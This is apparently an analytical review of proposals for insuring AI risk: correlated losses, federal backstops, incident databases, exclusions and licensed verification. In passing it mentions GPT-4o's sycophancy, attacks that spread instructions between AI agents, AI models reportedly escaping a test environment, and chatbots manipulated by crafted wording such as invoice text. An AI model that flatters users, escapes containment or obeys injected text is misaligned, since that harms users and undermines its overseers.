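Reinsurers are cautious about AI because a failure that hits many policyholders at once can cost far more in one year than separate failures with the same average annual cost. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, and each has a 1 percent chance every year of an AI failure that costs $1 million. The insurer should expect 100 claims a year, costing $100 million in total.

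If the failures are independent, the yearly total stays close to its average of $100 million. The standard deviation, which measures how much the total varies from year to year, is the square root of 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 10 claims ($10 million). The worst year in a hundred would cost about $123 million.

Now suppose all 10,000 firms use the same model, and it fails for all of them or for none. The expected cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The standard deviation is about $1 billion.

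Customers pay for this difference in their premiums, because an insurer needs enough capital to survive a bad year and its investors want a return on that capital. At a 5 percent return, holding an extra $30 million against independent failures adds $150 to each firm's premium, while holding an extra $9.9 billion against the shared failure adds $49,500. In both cases, the premium must also cover each firm's expected loss of $10,000.

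| How the failures are linked | Expected cost per year | Standard deviation | Cost in a year with a shared failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | $100 million | $10 million | – |
| A shared failure hits 1,000 firms | $100 million | $100 million | About $1.1 billion |
| A shared failure hits all 10,000 firms | $100 million | $1 billion | $10 billion |

In the middle row, the shared failure also happens once in a hundred years. It accounts for only a tenth of the expected cost but makes the standard deviation ten times larger. More generally, if the correlation between any two firms' failures is r, the standard deviation is √(1 + 9,999r) times the figure for independent failures, so a correlation of 0.01 multiplies it by about ten. Although adding customers makes independent losses more predictable, it also increases the loss from a shared failure.

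### How many firms one failure would hit

Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon shares Gregory Allen's worry about a defect in a widely used model. In remarks quoted by CSIS, he said insurers cannot afford a developer's mistake that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* considers this risk the only truly new problem that AI poses for insurers. Three developers supply more than 80 percent of the market, according to Trout and colleagues.

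Even so, one failure is unlikely to hit every customer. Trout and colleagues point out that each developer offers several families of models, which fail in different ways, and that most companies building software on these models keep a backup from another developer. A backup helps most in an outage, which everyone can see, and less when the model keeps running but gives wrong answers that nobody notices.

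Businesses also use the same model for different work. Suppose a quarter of the 10,000 firms use a faulty model, a fifth of those use it for the task it gets wrong, and a fifth of that smaller group fail to catch the error. Then 100 firms suffer losses, and the insurer pays $100 million on top of an ordinary year's claims. The fractions are invented, but ordinary differences between firms can sharply reduce a shared loss in this way.

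In 2025 OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later because many users found the model sycophantic. The change reached all kinds of customers at once. It could have been dangerous in a chatbot that talked to people with delusions, but it posed much less risk to a firm that used the model to sort invoices.

Some causes could affect firms whichever model they use. Trout and colleagues give these examples:

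- A court ruling or new law could make many deployers liable for the same conduct. Unexpected changes in liability law helped bring the US general liability market close to collapse in the 1980s.
- An attack could exploit a weakness common to all models, such as instructions that spread from one AI agent to another. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks, but none has yet caused a major loss.
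- Large numbers of AI agents could react to one another and make a small problem worse, much as trading programs have caused sudden market crashes.

The legal risk may be growing. The Trump administration has embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, according to Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*.

A shared failure can also lead to claims under several kinds of policy. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) describes four scenarios from the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM, each involving different policies: a deepfake payment fraud, a data breach, a defective output that harms other people, and an outage at an important AI provider. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, from the risk modeler CyberCube, likewise tells insurers to treat AI as a challenge across many types of insurance. An insurer that sells a customer three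 policies could receive claims under all of them after one failure.

Of these events, the outage is the easiest to imagine hitting thousands of businesses on the same day. But those businesses would mainly lose sales, which their CGL policies do not cover anyway, so CG 40 47 gives insurers little extra protection. A defective output could lead to many CGL claims, but only if it injured people or damaged property, and the claims might arrive over several years.

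Reinsurers can pool some correlated losses, although Allen writes that they cannot. A hurricane hits thousands of policyholders at once, and reinsurers cover hurricanes by combining them with unrelated risks, such as earthquakes on other continents. They could cover AI failures the same way if they could estimate the losses and limit their share. Trout and colleagues expect catastrophes costing in the low tens of billions of dollars to strain private insurers without exceeding their capacity, and expect almost no private cover above about $50 billion. The case for government help therefore depends on how large and how uncertain the losses are, as well as on how many firms they hit together.

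### The developers' own insurance

A developer is exposed to claims from across its customer base, and its insurance may cover only a small part of them. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to CSIS. That is a fifth of the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay to settle copyright claims. OpenAI may have bought more cover since. Kalinich, whose firm arranged the policy, said the insurance industry did not yet have enough capacity for the leading developers. A very large company can buy several billion dollars of cover in older types of insurance, such as property.

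CSIS says Anthropic would pay its settlement from its own balance sheet. Sellers reported in October 2026 that the company's filing for a public share sale shows insurance did not fully cover the settlement, so insurers may have paid part of it. The filing also discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without limit. These protect the recipients, but a single failure could bring many claims back to Anthropic.

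OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up a captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures. Microsoft, Meta and Google already use captives for some of their cyber and platform risks. A captive can have tax advantages and can buy reinsurance, but otherwise it pays claims with its owner's money. Suppose a developer puts $400 million into a captive and then loses a $1 billion lawsuit. The captive pays $400 million and the developer pays the other $600 million, so the developer's total loss is the same as it would have been without the captive.

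Captives therefore do little to protect deployers. A developer that has set money aside may be better able to pay a claim, but its standard contract still limits how much a business customer can recover.

### How the $100 billion estimate was made

Trout and colleagues write that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could reduce US GDP by several trillion dollars over five years. The $100 billion is an assumption, not the result of a loss model. They do not say how likely such a disaster is, and Rosanes accordingly describes it as a risk scenario.

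The estimate of the wider economic cost is based on the attacks of 11 September 2001 and on two studies of hypothetical cyberattacks, published in 2014 and 2015 by the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies. One study covered malicious code and the other an attack on the US power grid. In scenarios like these, the lost output can reach trillions of dollars.

The 2001 attacks support a much smaller multiplier, since their total cost of about $150 billion was less than three times the $56 billion in direct losses. At that ratio, $100 billion in direct damage would lead to about $270 billion in total losses. A total loss of several trillion dollars from the same damage would require a ratio of at least 20 to one.

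An AI disaster could have wider effects than the 2001 attacks, because AI investment now makes up so much of the economy's growth. Trout and colleagues suggest that investors might pull out of AI companies while businesses stopped adopting the technology and insurers withdrew cover. Their account is coherent, but it doesn't show how far the damage would spread. They also ask risk modelers to estimate the losses to expect once in 100 or 250 years, which would be a better basis for planning a backstop.

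### Three existing backstops

Allen wants Congress to prepare a backstop for catastrophic AI losses. He compares it to the US nuclear program in some places and to the US terrorism program in others, but he prefers the nuclear design in his detailed recommendation. The two programs work very differently, and the British terrorism pool differs from both.

| | Price-Anderson Act (US nuclear power, 1957) | Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (US, 2002) | Pool Re (UK terrorism, 1993) |
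|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A nuclear accident | An attack that the Treasury secretary certifies as terrorism | An attack that the UK Treasury certifies as terrorism |
| Who pays first | Private insurers, up to about $500 million | Each insurer, up to 20 percent of its yearly premiums in the types of insurance covered | Each insurer, up to a set amount |
| Who pays next | All reactor operators, up to about $13 billion | The government pays 80 percent of the rest and insurers pay 20 percent | A shared fund built from insurers' premiums |
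| What happens after that | Congress decides how to compensate further losses | Payments stop at $100 billion a year | The UK Treasury lends money, which Pool Re repays |

Governments created all three after private insurers would not cover the risk alone. According to CSIS, insurers refused to cover commercial nuclear power at any price that utilities could pay. Britain created Pool Re after two large IRA bombs in London drove reinsurers out of its market for terrorism cover.

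Under Price-Anderson, reactor operators pay for one another's accidents. They owe the money only after an accident, so they do not need to keep $13 billion in a fund. The act limits the operators' liability and leaves compensation above the limit to Congress, so victims have no automatic claim on public money, although Trout and colleagues describe the government as the third layer.

The American terrorism program also requires insurers to offer terrorism cover. A similar requirement would matter for AI, because a backstop that only reimburses insurers for paid claims does not help a customer whose policy excludes the loss. If insurers could keep the CG 40 47 exclusion in their policies, there might be few AI claims for the government to share. Allen's recommendation does not mention a duty to offer AI cover.

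Some AI losses might already qualify under the terrorism programs. The American act applies to cyberattacks that the Treasury secretary certifies as terrorism, and since 2018 Pool Re has covered physical damage from cyberterrorism. An attacker's use of AI would not necessarily disqualify a loss. Losses from an accidental defect in a model would not qualify under either program.

### A $30 billion loss

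Suppose Congress set up an AI program in which private insurers paid the first $500 million of covered losses, an industry pool paid the next $20 billion, and the government paid the rest. If a faulty model caused $30 billion in covered losses, the government would pay $9.5 billion.

| Total loss | Private insurance | Industry pool | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $0.5 billion | $4.5 billion | $0 |
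| $30 billion | $0.5 billion | $20 billion | $9.5 billion |
| $100 billion | $0.5 billion | $20 billion | $79.5 billion |

Allen attributes a similar design to Trout and colleagues, with about $500 million of private cover and a pool in the low tens of billions of dollars. But Trout and colleagues give $500 million as the size of the first layer of nuclear cover, and they call the proportions of their AI design illustrative. Nobody has yet calculated how large the layers of an AI program should be.

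The industry pool would be harder to fund than its nuclear equivalent. The United States has roughly 100 reactors, so a $13 billion assessment comes to about $130 million per reactor. If five AI developers shared a $20 billion assessment equally, each would owe $4 billion. If the developer that caused the disaster went bankrupt, the other four would owe $5 billion each.

AI developers might have to pay just as investors were losing confidence in them. A serious AI failure could lower every developer's share price and make it harder for them to borrow. Insurers could suffer too, because they invest some of their premiums in the stock market, where AI companies have produced much of the recent growth.

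Congress could instead spread the cost over the businesses that use AI. If 5 million businesses shared the $20 billion, each would owe $4,000. But many of them would have had nothing to do with the faulty model and no way to make it safer.

The size of the private layer is also harder to define than for a reactor. If the $500 million refers to the developer's own policy, it leaves out the deployers' insurance. If the failure led to claims against 10,000 deployers, each with a $1 million policy that covered AI, their insurers could owe up to $10 billion before the pool paid anything. Allen recognizes that an AI program would need a new way to divide the first losses among developers, deployers and their insurers, but he does not propose one.

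### Subsidy and moral hazard

The backstop would have an expected cost even if it never paid out. If there were a 1 in 100 chance each year that the government would have to pay $9.5 billion, the expected cost would be $95 million a year. By charging nothing for the guarantee, the government would be giving the industry that amount even in years without a disaster. Allen says the backstop will cost nothing if private insurers turn out to manage without help, because it will never pay out, but this is true only of the money spent.

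Trout and colleagues call the terrorism program a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. The government does not charge insurers upfront for this coverage, although it can recover some of its payments later through a surcharge on policies. Price-Anderson has brought the government a modest net profit, according to the same report. A fee for an AI backstop would answer much of the subsidy objection, but the government would need to estimate the risk to set it fairly.

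Moral hazard is a problem even if the industry pays most of the loss. Suppose an $80 million safety test would halve a developer's yearly chance of causing the $30 billion disaster, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. The test would reduce the total expected loss by $150 million a year, so it is worth doing. But if the developer has to pay only its $4 billion share of the pool, the test would reduce its own expected loss by only about $20 million a year, so it has a financial reason to skip the test.

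The five developers together would save $100 million, more than the test costs, so they would have a reason to require such tests of one another or to charge more to a member that refused. This is the best argument for Allen's layered design over a program in which the government pays soon after private insurers do. It works only if the developers can check one another's safety measures.

Trout and colleagues add that the government already creates some moral hazard, because companies expect it to help after a disaster whether or not it has promised to. If it made an explicit promise, it could demand something in return, such as security measures, more openness or a fee. The government could also give insurers summary results from classified tests of AI models, which no private company could produce.

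Cristian Trout, that report's lead author, had earlier proposed that the government insure large developers directly, without private insurers (Trout, 2024). Participation would be compulsory, and fees would be based on risk, so safer developers would pay less. But the government would have to judge risks that private insurers say they can't price, and developers would probably lobby for lower fees.

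### Defining the event that triggers payment

The government also needs to know when it has to pay. Allen wants the law to specify the kind of model failure, the size of the total loss and the official who certifies it. He cites the Merck dispute as an example of what happens when an old definition is applied to a new kind of loss.

A nuclear accident happens at a known site, but an AI failure could show up as thousands of separate mistakes over many months. Suppose the backstop applies to any single failure that costs more than $1 billion, and a model's wrong medical advice leads to $1.5 billion in claims. If the developer released three versions of the model over those months, and each caused $500 million of the losses, the government could argue that there were three failures and that none qualifies. The insurers would argue that all three versions had the same defect, so the losses count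 as one failure.

Settling the dispute would require records of which version of the model each clinic had used and of the model's output. Some clinics might have changed the model's instructions or ignored warnings, so a court could have to decide case by case whether the model or the clinic had caused the harm.

Congress could avoid these questions by basing the trigger on total AI losses in a year. But that total would rise as more businesses used AI, even if the technology became safer. The government could then pay for ordinary accidents that insurers should be able to cover.

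A certifying official would not remove all uncertainty. The US Treasury never certified the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing as an act of terrorism under the insurance program, although few people doubted that it was one. Insurers would be unwise to assume that an AI failure would be certified quickly, since even its cause might be in dispute.

### Preparing the backstop but delaying it

Insurers have too few claims to show how large the federal backstop should be, an objection Allen accepts. He wants Congress to prepare the program now but leave it inactive until better incident data are available, because a backstop approved earlier would be "authorized in the dark".

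Trout and colleagues agree that better data are needed but think it would be a mistake to wait until it is clear what an AI catastrophe would look like. After the 2001 attacks, insurers withdrew terrorism cover before the government had a program ready. If Congress had already agreed on the trigger and layers for an AI backstop, it could act much faster in a similar crisis. Allen's plan would allow Congress to act that quickly only if the preparation produced a nearly finished law.

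Incident reports may also be less useful for this purpose than Allen suggests. They could show how often chatbots give bad advice and what a typical claim costs. But 10,000 reports of small, separate errors would not show how much a failure of a widely used model would cost if no such failure had happened yet. To estimate that, insurers would need to work out which customers use the same model for similar tasks and what would happen if it failed.

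Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that US insurers already have to price hypothetical attacks for the federal terrorism insurance program, and argues that the government should run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Unlike an incident database, this exercise could begin before there were many losses to record. The results would depend heavily on the scenarios the government chose, but they would at least show which insurers had the same exposure.

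Insurers can price a risk with little claims data, as nuclear insurers have shown. Trout and colleagues report that by the 1970s these insurers were estimating the risk of accidents with remarkable accuracy, partly because engineers inspected the plants. This is an encouraging precedent for insuring a few large developers, but it is less relevant to deployers, since no insurer could send an engineer to inspect every chatbot.

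### Compulsory insurance

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, wants governments to make AI companies buy liability insurance, as they do with nuclear operators. According to CSIS, he argues that insurers would examine developers before covering them, which would push developers to invest in safety. Compulsory cover would give insurers the kind of power over AI developers that they had over factory safety once employers had to buy workers' compensation insurance.

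A law requiring developers to carry insurance can't make insurers offer enough of it. If the law required each developer to carry $10 billion but insurers would sell only $300 million, developers would have to put up the rest themselves, get help from the government or stop operating. A lower requirement would be easier to meet but would leave the largest losses uninsured.

An insurance requirement also does little to discourage harm that is too large for anyone to pay for. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would exceed any plausible insurance coverage and bankrupt the developer, so the developer would have no additional financial reason to prevent an even larger disaster.

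*Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) recommends compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI and higher punitive damages for catastrophic risks that insurers cannot cover. Suppose a developer's carelessness caused $10 million of harm and created a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $100 billion disaster. The expected cost of that disaster was $100 million, so a court could add that amount to the damages, making the developer pay for the risk while it still had money.

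The court would need to estimate the 1 in 1,000 chance, which is the kind of number insurers say they don't have. Higher punitive damages could also make ordinary AI liability harder to insure. Trout and colleagues mention limiting or banning such damages as one way to make the risk more insurable, and note that scholars disagree about the effects.

The version in Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) may help deployers most. It would make developers liable, up to a limit, for catastrophic AI events even if they had been careful, and would require them to buy insurance. The liability would be exclusive, so victims could not sue the deployers. A clinic would not need its own cover for claims from a catastrophic failure of its AI model, though it would still need cover for ordinary mistakes. Developers would probably charge more for their models to recover some of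 the cost.

### Developer mutuals and catastrophe bonds

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), by Dattani and two colleagues from AIUC, proposes a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, for the leading AI developers. Members would have their own money at risk, which would give them a reason to enforce safety standards, review one another's incidents and pay for shared research. The $80 million safety test needed this kind of peer checking.

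The idea comes partly from nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, reactor operators set up an institute to inspect plants and share incident data, and a mutual insurer gave discounts to plants that did well. Trout and colleagues report that serious accidents then became much rarer. But operators created these bodies because they had large uninsured losses of their own, such as damage to their plants. An AI mutual would also have to deal with claims by outsiders.

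An insurance pool funded by AI developers would have only a few members, which limits how much money it could raise and how well it could spread the risk. Five developers that each contributed $1 billion could pay a sixth of a $30 billion loss. If an attack worked on every member's models, they could all need the money at once. They are also close competitors and might not want rivals to examine their safety failures.

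Insurers can also raise money from investors by selling catastrophe bonds. An insurer might sell a three-year, $200 million bond, keep the money in a trust, and pay the investors a high rate of interest. If a specified AI catastrophe happens during the three years, the insurer uses the money in the trust to pay claims and the investors lose it. Otherwise, the investors get it back.

The bonds would draw on investors around the world, who have much more money than insurers. But every dollar of cover requires a dollar in the trust, which makes the bonds expensive, and Trout and colleagues say such bonds supply only about 0.5 percent of cover in the cyber market. Investors would also know much less than the developers about how likely a failure was, so they might demand a very high return or refuse to buy. The bonds would also need a precise trigger, which could lead to the same arguments as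 in the federal program over whether three faulty versions of a model count as one failure.

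## Proposals for incident data, review of exclusions and licensed verification

Gregory Allen wants Congress to delay the federal backstop until better information is available. His paper for CSIS proposes three other measures, partly to supply that information. A national database would collect reports of AI incidents, a working group of state insurance commissioners would review the exclusions, and licensed private bodies would check AI systems. These measures would also apply to ordinary losses, such as an injury to one customer who followed a chatbot's advice.

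### An incident database at NIST

The database would give insurers data they lack on how often AI losses happen and what they cost. Allen would place it at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards. Firms would report routine incidents voluntarily and anonymously, but the law would require them to report severe ones.

The model for voluntary reports is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for the Federal Aviation Administration since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers send it tens of thousands of reports a year, many about near misses that no regulator would otherwise hear of. NASA removes identifying details, and people who file a report get some protection from enforcement. Allen thinks companies would report AI failures on similar terms, and that NIST could start collecting the reports without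 new legislation.

NIST would find it harder to make that offer. The FAA can promise a pilot leniency because it is the agency that would punish the pilot. NIST does not punish companies for AI failures, and it cannot make promises on behalf of a state attorney general or an injured patient. A hospital that reported its AI system for misreading scans would also have its own copy of the report, which a patient's lawyer might obtain. Allen says a statute could protect reports from being obtained this way, but he mentions this only for compulsory reports. Voluntary reports probably need the same protection, since a firm that fears a lawsuit can choose not to report.

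In November, President Trump's AI task force urged federal agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for at least 12 months so that AI companies would report critical incidents (Eastland, 2026, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*). A month earlier, the task force had warned developers of unspecified consequences if they failed to report. The new advice covers cyber incidents and action by regulators, but it does not stop private lawsuits or set up a database that insurers could use.

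Compulsory reports would cover severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure. Congress would have to define which incidents count and how quickly firms must report them. Allen points to an Illinois law, signed in July 2026, that gives developers of the most advanced models 72 hours to report a critical safety incident.

He sees a "remarkable consensus" for incident reporting among the insurance industry, its academic critics, a Brussels think tank and the Illinois legislature. Their proposals differ more than this suggests. The industry report by Trout and colleagues recommends a voluntary database, while Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to require reports. The Illinois law applies to developers, so insurers would learn little from it about the clinics, shops and builders that buy general liability policies. As of December 2026, NIST does not appear to have begun work on Allen's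 database.

### From incident counts to a premium

To set a premium from incident reports, an insurer also needs to know how many businesses were exposed to the risk and what share of incidents were reported. Suppose the database received 400 reports in a year of chatbots giving advice that injured a customer, and the average injury cost $100,000. If 40,000 businesses ran such chatbots, the rate would be 1 in 100 and the expected loss $1,000 per business. If 4 million businesses ran them, the expected loss would be $10. If firms reported only a tenth of their incidents, both expected losses would be ten times higher.

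Aviation has a good measure of exposure, because other records show how many flights take off. But nobody knows what share of near misses pilots report, so even aviation's voluntary reports do not give a reliable accident rate. For AI, the Census Bureau's survey estimates only how many firms use it at all, which is too crude a measure. An insurer would want to know how many conversations a chatbot had with customers, or how many orders an agent placed. Firms could include these totals in their incident reports, but firms that had no incidents would also have to submit theirs to the database.

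Costs are also difficult to collect. A firm that reports an injury within 72 hours cannot know what it will pay to settle a lawsuit two years later. If NIST had removed the firm's name by then, it could not easily add the settlement to the right report. NIST would have to keep a confidential record of which firm filed each report, which might make firms less willing to report.

Trout and colleagues cite the Closed Claims Project as one of their precedents. In that project, anesthesiologists studied insurers' files on closed malpractice claims, so they could see both the cause of an injury and the amount paid. The files did not include operations that went well, so the anesthesiologists could not use them to work out how often injuries happened. Trout and colleagues treat incident data as only one of eight components that AI insurance needs. The others include catastrophe models, standards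 and monitoring.

Insurers have some of the data an incident database would lack, such as how many policies they have sold and what they paid on each claim. If those that still cover AI losses asked every customer how it used AI and pooled their records, they could calculate a claim rate for each kind of use. Allen is right that no insurer could do this alone, but each one that excludes AI losses would remove its customers' claims from the pool.

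Incident reports can still be useful without a rate. Hinton reports that in Erin Kenneally's study of public incidents, harmful outputs were a small share of all incidents but a disproportionate share of the most extreme ones. An insurer could use that finding to decide what to ask applicants or where to set a sublimit. Allen's database would probably improve safety advice and policy wording well before insurers could use it to set reliable prices.

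### Whether reports would help attackers

Allen argues that AI incident reports need fewer safeguards than cyber reports because disclosing an unrepaired software flaw shows attackers how to break in. He says disclosing that an AI system invented a medical code or approved a fraudulent invoice "gives attackers nothing comparable".

That seems right for the medical code, but the invoice is a poor example. If the report gave the wording that got the invoice past the AI system, other criminals could send similar invoices to every firm that used the same model. The developer might need weeks to correct the weakness, and some customers might keep using the old version. In Allen's own account of the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment through a previously unknown weakness in the software meant to contain them, so a detailed report published before the repair would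 have helped attackers.

Kenneally's study gives Allen some support. Standard cyber precautions would have helped in so few cases that most were probably not conventional break-ins. But those cases could include someone manipulating a chatbot with cleverly worded requests, which passwords and software updates do not prevent.

NIST could handle the problem by publishing counts and general causes immediately and withholding the details of any attack until the developer had fixed the weakness. Reports of plain mistakes could be as open as Allen suggests, but reports of attacks would need much the same protection as those in a cyber database, and someone at NIST would have to tell the two apart.

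### A review of the exclusions by state commissioners

Each state insurance commissioner sees only the filings made in that state, and Allen says no institution has a national picture of what businesses can and cannot insure. He wants the NAIC, the commissioners' association, to convene a working group with advice from the Treasury and Commerce departments. Its work would have three parts:

- recommend how broad AI exclusions should be, with possible exceptions for harms such as bodily injury, privacy breaches and employment discrimination;
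- publish a national map of the gaps in cover that the exclusions leave;
- set a deadline for insurers to declare, for each type of policy, whether they cover AI expressly, cover it silently or exclude it.

The recommendation on breadth could make the most difference to deployers. If commissioners refused any general liability exclusion that removed cover for bodily injury, insurers could not use CG 40 47 in its present form, though they could still use CG 40 48. The furniture store would keep its cover for the customer's broken hip. But the NAIC cannot impose a rule on the states, so each commissioner would decide whether to follow the recommendation. Commissioners also have little control over the wording of surplus-lines policies.

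Allen wants the group to act before exclusions for AI agents arrive. He reports that ISO confirmed on 10 July 2026 that it was drafting them, although elsewhere he says its parent company, Verisk, was only "weighing" them. But he also says the incident database should come first, because the group can't judge whether the exclusions are too broad without knowing which AI failures cause losses. A new database would take years to supply that knowledge, which conflicts with the urgency of his plan. Commissioners could avoid the wait by deciding on principle, for example, that a general liability policy should cover physical injuries whatever tool the business used.

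According to Allen, the map would be cheap to produce because states already hold the filings. But filings do not show which exclusions insurers actually use, so commissioners would also have to ask them how many policies carry each one. This is realistic, since the NAIC already publishes the number of cyber policies in force each year.

### Whether a deadline would produce more exclusions

Allen bases the deadline on Lloyd's 2019 order, after which most insurers chose to exclude cyber losses. He accepts that a deadline for AI would also produce "some new exclusions". But he expects customers to demand cover once they can see they have none, and insurers to start pricing it once they have stated their position.

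The number of new exclusions could be large. If 20 of 100 general liability insurers excluded AI before the deadline and three-quarters of the rest then did the same, the total would rise to 80. An underwriter with no data on AI has an obvious reason to choose the exclusion. Competition might restrain insurers more this time, because liability prices were falling in 2026 and customers could move to an insurer that kept the cover.

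Whether customers would gain from a deadline depends on how strong their silent cover is. A furniture store with a general liability policy that doesn't mention AI would probably have its injury claim paid, so a deadline would give it certainty but put good cover at risk. A firm whose professional liability policy may or may not treat a chatbot's answers as a professional service has less to lose. Commissioners could reduce the damage by applying the deadline first to types of policy where cover is in doubt, or by protecting bodily injury cover before setting any deadline.

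The Lloyd's order allowed insurers two answers, cover or exclusion. Allen's version would helpfully add a third, letting an insurer declare that it covers AI silently. The insurer could then keep its old wording and confirm that AI losses fall under it. The customer would benefit only if that confirmation bound the insurer in court.

A declaration would not settle every dispute. Allen cites the Delaware ruling against Meta as a test of silent cover, but Meta could have lost the same argument about deliberate conduct even under a policy that expressly covered AI.

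### What the commissioners' association has done

The NAIC's AI work in 2026 dealt with a different subject, insurers' own use of AI. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026) reports that the NAIC's August meeting covered how regulators should examine the way insurers govern their AI. Draft minutes in meeting materials from the NAIC (2026), dated 31 August, record a similar presentation by the rating agency AM Best. Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* describes an expanded trial of methods for evaluating insurers' AI systems.

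All of this concerns AI that insurers use themselves, for example to set prices or handle claims. So does the model bulletin on AI that the NAIC adopted in December 2023. There is no public sign that the association has convened a group on AI exclusions. Individual states have refused a few filings under the system of 50 separate state judgments that Allen hoped to replace.

### How licensed verification would work

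Allen's last proposal addresses information asymmetry. An independent verification organization, or IVO, would test AI systems against set risk standards under a government license, and the owner of a system that passed would gain some legal benefit. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes the original bargain as one in which a company would volunteer to meet a heightened standard of care in one area of risk, such as children's safety, and receive some protection from liability in return. Allen compares this to the SAFETY Act of 2002, which limits liability for antiterrorism products that the federal government has vetted.

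Verifiers need a standard to test against. AIUC-1, the standard for AI agents that AIUC requires its insurance customers to meet, is the first with a direct link to insurance. Meeting it gives companies access to cover but no legal protection. Allen expects other standards to follow, and wants NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to bring the standards' authors together, settle common definitions and publish a shared framework that regulators could adopt, as they do with fire codes.

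A shared framework would spare a software company from having to pass a different test for each insurer. It would help insurers only if systems that pass cause fewer or smaller losses. Without published loss records, outsiders can't yet tell whether an AIUC-1 certificate predicts fewer claims.

### Connecticut and Ohio

Connecticut was the first state to enact a pilot. Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) lets the Department of Consumer Protection approve up to five IVOs. The pilot's section of the act takes effect on 1 October 2027, although Allen gives the starting date as 1 July 2027. The pilot ends on 31 March 2031, but the department must evaluate it by the end of 2028, 15 months after it begins. By then there may be few verified systems to study, and there will probably be no finished lawsuits.

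The legal benefit is small. A company sued for personal injury or property damage can show the court that an IVO had verified its model, if the verification covered the harm. The act does not specify how much weight the court should give this evidence. The company cannot use it against the state attorney general or a state agency, and it loses the benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or ignored a correction the IVO required.

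Ohio's House Bill 628 would go much further, according to CSIS. Courts would presume that a verified company was not liable for harms in the verified category. To overcome the presumption, the victim would need clear and convincing evidence that the company committed intentional misconduct, made a material misrepresentation to the IVO, or concealed risks it discovered later. The bill was still in committee in early August 2026.

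Suppose the customer injured by the loft bed sues the company behind the chatbot and proves that the company carelessly skipped a basic test. In Connecticut, the company could point to its verification, but the jury could still find it negligent. In Ohio, proof of carelessness would not be enough for the customer to win.

The Ohio presumption could lower insurance premiums without making anyone safer. Suppose a verified product injures 20 people a year and each injury leads to a $400,000 claim, totaling $8 million. If verification led to improvements that prevented five injuries, liability insurers would pay $6 million. If it prevented none but the presumption defeated 15 of the 20 claims, they would pay only $2 million, and the victims or their health insurers would bear the other $6 million. A low premium for a verified system would therefore be weak evidence that the system was safe. Weil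 and Arnold (2025) make the related point in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance is unlikely to make companies bear the costs they cause unless the companies are liable for those costs.

### The California law and the federal bill

California's Senate Bill 813 originally included a similar presumption, that a developer whose system held a certificate had taken reasonable care. In its analysis of the bill, the California Senate Judiciary Committee called this an "immunity shield" and noted that the sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier. Fathom, which also paid for Allen's paper, may therefore have stood to gain from the idea's adoption. The California Chamber of Commerce and the state's consumer attorneys both opposed the bill.

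Legislators then rewrote it several times. One 2026 version would have made IVOs what the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called "super-auditors", able to judge whether a system exceeded the minimum legal requirements. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that the bill became law on 9 September 2026, five days after Allen's paper came out. The law requires a state agency to take steps toward selecting and regulating IVOs by 1 January 2028. Its official summary no longer mentions any presumption or other protection from liability, so Allen's description of a bill that would confer a "safe harbor" is out of date.

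Without a legal benefit, companies in California will need some other reason to seek verification. Allen suggests that the state's elected insurance commissioner could encourage insurers to offer lower premiums or restored cover for verified systems. This would test the idea better than a legal presumption would, because insurers would have to judge whether a verified system was cheaper to insure.

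Allen describes the Great American AI Act, a congressional discussion draft from June 2026 that would make the largest developers hire a licensed IVO within a year and again every six months. Six weeks before his paper appeared, two of the draft's sponsors introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) says the bill would require independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size. It would also replace differing state rules on catastrophic risk with a national standard. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July, and it had not moved further by September.

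| Scheme | Who approves the verifiers | What a verified company gains | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | No public body | Access to AIUC's insurance | In use |
| Connecticut, Public Act 26-100 | Department of Consumer Protection | Evidence it can use in private injury and property suits | Law, effective October 2027 |
| Ohio, House Bill 628 | State attorney general | A strong presumption against liability | In committee in August |
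| California, Senate Bill 813 | Government Operations Agency | No liability protection in the official summary | Law, with agency action due by January 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal government | Compliance with a legal duty | In House committees in September |

The federal bill would do the least for a business that has lost AI cover. Fathom says the bill holds developers and verifiers to one standard, adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk. An insurer can't use an audit of whether a model could help someone build a weapon to estimate how often the model gives bad advice about garden chemicals.

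The White House's nonbinding accord with the leading developers also endorses outside auditors. According to Eastland, the accord concerns cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and unintended actions by AI models. Unintended actions are the most relevant of these to a deployer's insurer.

### Gabriel Weil's objection

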